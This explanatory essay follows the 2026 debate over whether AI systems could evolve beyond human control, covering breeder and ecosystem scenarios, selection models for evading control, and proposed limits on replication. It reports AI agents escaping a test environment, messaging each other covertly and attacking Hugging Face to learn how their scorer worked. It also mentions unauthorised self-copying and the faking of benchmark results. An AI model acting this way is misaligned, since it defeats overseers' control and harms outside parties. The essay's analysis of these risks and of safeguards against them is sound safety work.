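### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, argued that this condition might soon be met. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in the history of life. The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

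AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are examples of the breeder scenario. The classic digital example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a sealed computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone scoring them. Parasites evolve there, as they do in many such simulations, and *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* shows how that can happen. A mutation deletes part of a program that copies others, so the program can no longer copy anything. Because it still resembles the working programs, it can get past their defences and be copied by them.

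Neither kind of program is intelligent, which is why Müller and colleagues think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human ability. The press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), cites the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals' behaviour without having a brain. *Robot Evolution* makes the same point about physical robots, which could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if they worked together like ants or wasps.

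Boudry first replied in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. His longer critique, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disputes the claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine is edging towards an ecosystem. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring, and no agent has ever reproduced outside the experiment. The system's design supports him, since the researchers' own software picks every parent, as it also did in the main hyperagent experiments.

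Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are a harder case for Boudry. Müller and colleagues say that so many people copy, modify and select these models that the process looks more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for obedience, but a platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and an adversary may select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that the process is still breeding, even with a thousand breeders. Countless farmers produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages without any central plan, and their different aims made the lineages develop in different ways.

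His answer works as long as the aims differ. If users who disagree about everything else all prefer models that are hard to block or filter, their deliberate choices will increase that trait in every lineage, even though none of them chose that overall result.

### How imperfect control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues' most general warning is that imperfect attempts to control an evolving population will select for the ability to evade control. For example, widespread use of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. They expect evolving AI to develop similar resistance unless the control is completely effective.

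A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this could go. Suppose one self-copying system in a million is better than the others at evading control, and its kind doubles relative to the rest each generation. After t generations, the ratio of evaders to others is

2ᵗ/1,000,000.

The evaders make up only 0.1% of the population after 10 generations and 3% after 15, but more than half after 20. With an advantage of 10% instead of 100%, they would take about 145 generations to reach half. Evaders can have the 100% advantage even if defenders catch nearly all of them. If defenders catch 98% of ordinary copies and 96% of evaders, evaders survive at twice the rate of ordinary copies.

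This calculation covers only a variant's share of the population, though, and a variant whose share is growing can still die out if the population shrinks. As with Eigen's error threshold, a variant persists only if each copy leaves more than one surviving copy on average. Suppose every system makes five copies and defenders destroy 90% of them. Each system then leaves an average of 0.5 surviving copies, and the population dies out. A variant that loses only 70% of its copies leaves an average of 1.5 and will tend to grow. The defenders can therefore succeed if they eliminate the population before such a variant appears.

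Suppose also that one copy in a million has the necessary change. If the outbreak starts with 1,000 systems, they and their descendants make about 10,000 copies before dying out, so the chance that the variant appears is about 1%. If it starts with a million systems, they make about ten million copies, and about ten will have the change. Control can therefore succeed without being perfect, provided it is strong and starts early. But a system that can redesign itself might find the change far more often than once in a million copies. At one in a thousand, even the small outbreak would produce about ten such variants. According to the press release, AI evolution could be faster than biological evolution partly because an AI system could improve itself by design instead of waiting for random mutations.

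The harshest treatment isn't always the best one in biology either. According to *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, experience in agriculture suggests that resistance spreads more slowly when farmers contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them. Containment can work partly because the surviving susceptible pests compete with the resistant ones. In medicine, the same paper finds that containment would help in some situations and fail sooner than standard treatment in others. Few people would want to leave some rogue AI systems running so that they compete with resistant ones, so the comparison is mainly an argument for preventing escapes.

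Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, but he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have contained computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks docile AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones.

Both comparisons have limits. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they are a poor guide to replicators that evolve. Parasites that wipe out their only hosts die with them, but Hendrycks argues that AI systems may eventually stop depending on people. A parasite can also kill much of a host population without wiping it out.

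### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also argue that domestic animals are a misleading comparison. They say breeders selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect whether people could control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Boudry gives chess programs as a counterexample. Decades of selection have made them far better than any human player, but they are as easy to switch off as ever.

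The standard formula for selection on two traits at once can express both positions. Suppose capability and controllability each have a heritable variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.3, so that more capable variants tend to be slightly harder to control. If *a* is the strength of selection for capability and *b* the strength of selection for controllability, each generation changes the averages like this:

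capability: a − 0.3b

controllability: b − 0.3a

These numbers are also only an illustration. With a = 1 and b = 0, capability rises by 1 per generation and controllability falls by 0.3. After ten generations, controllability has fallen by 3, which is three standard deviations of the original heritable variation, even though nobody selected for lower controllability.

Selecting for both capability and controllability can keep controllability from falling. With b = 0.3, controllability stays level and capability still rises by 0.91 per generation, only 9% less than it otherwise would. But if the covariance were −0.9, holding controllability steady would cut the gain in capability to 0.19 per generation, and breeders in a hurry would be tempted to select for capability alone.

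In these terms, Boudry's chess programs have a covariance near zero. Müller and colleagues expect it to be negative for general-purpose systems, because a more intelligent system can deceive people better. Neither side reports a measurement. A chess program also never acts outside the game, so it provides little evidence about agents with internet access.

The formula also assumes that breeders can select for controllability itself, but in practice they select for passing a test. If test scores have a covariance of 0.1 with real controllability and none with capability, breeders would have to select three times as strongly on the test as on capability to stay level. If capable systems learn to pass whether or not they are controllable, the covariance could fall to zero, and no amount of selection on the test would help.

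### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his critique into a *PNAS* commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded on his blog in *What Does AI Want?*. After the exchange, they still disagreed about whether current AI systems have interests, whether breeders can catch rare failures, and how soon AI systems might begin to reproduce on their own.

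Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, can give an AI system leverage over people. The system might use this to gain new abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that inherit its traits with some variation. Boudry doubts that current systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but its genes spread if the disguise works. By contrast, he says, fooling a user doesn't affect whether a language model in use gets copied. He thinks models that seem to deceive are imitating the people whose writing they learned from. *Instrumental succession* likewise warns against expecting engineered systems to behave like organisms, which natural selection shaped to reproduce.

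Boudry's test gives a different result for some systems people are already evolving. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of having offspring rises with its score, so a heritable habit of faking results could spread because it raised scores. The test also matters less for safety than for biology, since a person misled by a model is no better off if the model gained nothing from it.

Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and could easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system fails once in a million uses, testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. At that rate, a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred failures.

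Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but says breeders have always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genes for thousands of years. One consequence, mentioned in his earlier paper with Friederich, is that potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous varieties. A new potato reaches the market slowly, whereas a company can release a new model to millions of users in a day. Breeders of AI therefore have less time to find a rare failure before it does widespread harm.

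Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but they think it could start an ecosystem scenario. Boudry agrees that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, but he denies that current methods have brought us close to that point.

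For self-copying agents to evolve, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit and that affect how many survive. A self-copying agent that never changed would be more like an ordinary computer virus, which can do a lot of damage but doesn't adapt.

#### Acting before the evidence is in

Because so much is uncertain, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that when society could collapse, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

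Boudry objects that the principle leaves out what people lose by not using a technology. He blames it for air pollution deaths in countries that rejected nuclear power and for COVID-19 deaths in countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. He is more open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, like one that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended.

They also argued about Müller and colleagues' question of whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry pointed out that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for millions of years, whereas AI systems never have. The three replied that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before 2020 and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to foresee. If he is right, restricting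 self-copying in general makes more sense than trying to block each route in advance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One reader of Boudry's blog cited the attack as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked.

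These findings describe cooperation among agents running at the same time, and they show no evidence of inheritance or selection. The attack would count as evolution only if some agents had made altered copies of themselves, and those copies had spread or died out depending on what they inherited. The agents may have passed useful tricks to one another in their messages, which resembles the sideways copying that Boudry and Friederich consider only weakly Darwinian.

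The attack still matters for human control because it shows that agents can leave a test environment without any evolved drive to escape, and an ecosystem scenario would need some systems to get out. The attack also weakens Boudry's remark that AI systems just sit there until someone asks them for something, since these agents had a task but nobody had asked them to attack another company.

Developers could also pass such behaviour on by accident. If a company trained a new model on records of agents that had succeeded by breaking the rules, the model might learn to break them too, even though people controlled every step.

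### Limits on copying and records of descent

To keep control of evolving AI, Müller and colleagues propose restricting the ability of AI systems to replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing what gets rewarded so that deception brings no advantage. Restricting replication is an old idea in robotics. *Embodied artificial evolution* discussed the need for a kill switch in case physical machines evolved out of control, and *Robot Evolution* later proposed keeping reproduction in one central place.

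Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree about the most direct measure. The ban would also sacrifice few benefits, because most uses of AI don't require a system that copies itself without permission. The press release goes much further and says that central human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to reconcile with open weights, since anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it. Boudry's objection about lost benefits is stronger against this proposal than against the ban.

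Regulators would also need to know which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh's letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (10 July 2026) suggests checking every risky system for five properties that together could allow it to evolve. The last column of the table applies their list to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Property | What to look for | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
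| Replication | The system creates new instances by itself | Agents build their children, but the researchers' software chooses the parents |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist | Children inherit their parent's code |
| Variation | The system is rewritten, fine-tuned or merged, or modifies itself | Agents rewrite their own code |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, sales, survival or evasion favour some variants | Benchmark scores affect which agents become parents |
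| Access | The system can use browsers, command lines, cloud computers or robots | Agents can run commands and edit files |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has all five properties to some degree, yet people control its reproduction. Simply counting how many properties a system has would therefore flag many useful searches along with the dangerous systems. The breeder and ecosystem scenarios differ mainly in whether a system can copy itself without permission and whether it can reach computers that could run the copies (the first and last rows).

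Rana and Singh propose several limits on release. An agent should not be able to obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. It should run in an isolated environment, with an independent log of its riskier actions, and every variant should have a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Before release, developers should also test whether the agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

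They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools, model changes and reward models that each version inherited. If one version proved dangerous, its developer could find the others that shared the fault. Many evolutionary systems already store similar records, and Oved and colleagues used complete logs to follow an exploit as it spread through a population of programs.

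Lineage records are harder to keep when a system changes continuously. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its prompt, skills and memory during a single long run, with no clear break between generations. A developer would have to save the agent's state at regular intervals, or whenever the agent made an important change. Lineage records also depend on cooperation. A company can keep them for the agents it runs, but someone who downloads and modifies an open model can choose not to. Revoking a signature also won't stop a copy on a computer that doesn't check signatures.
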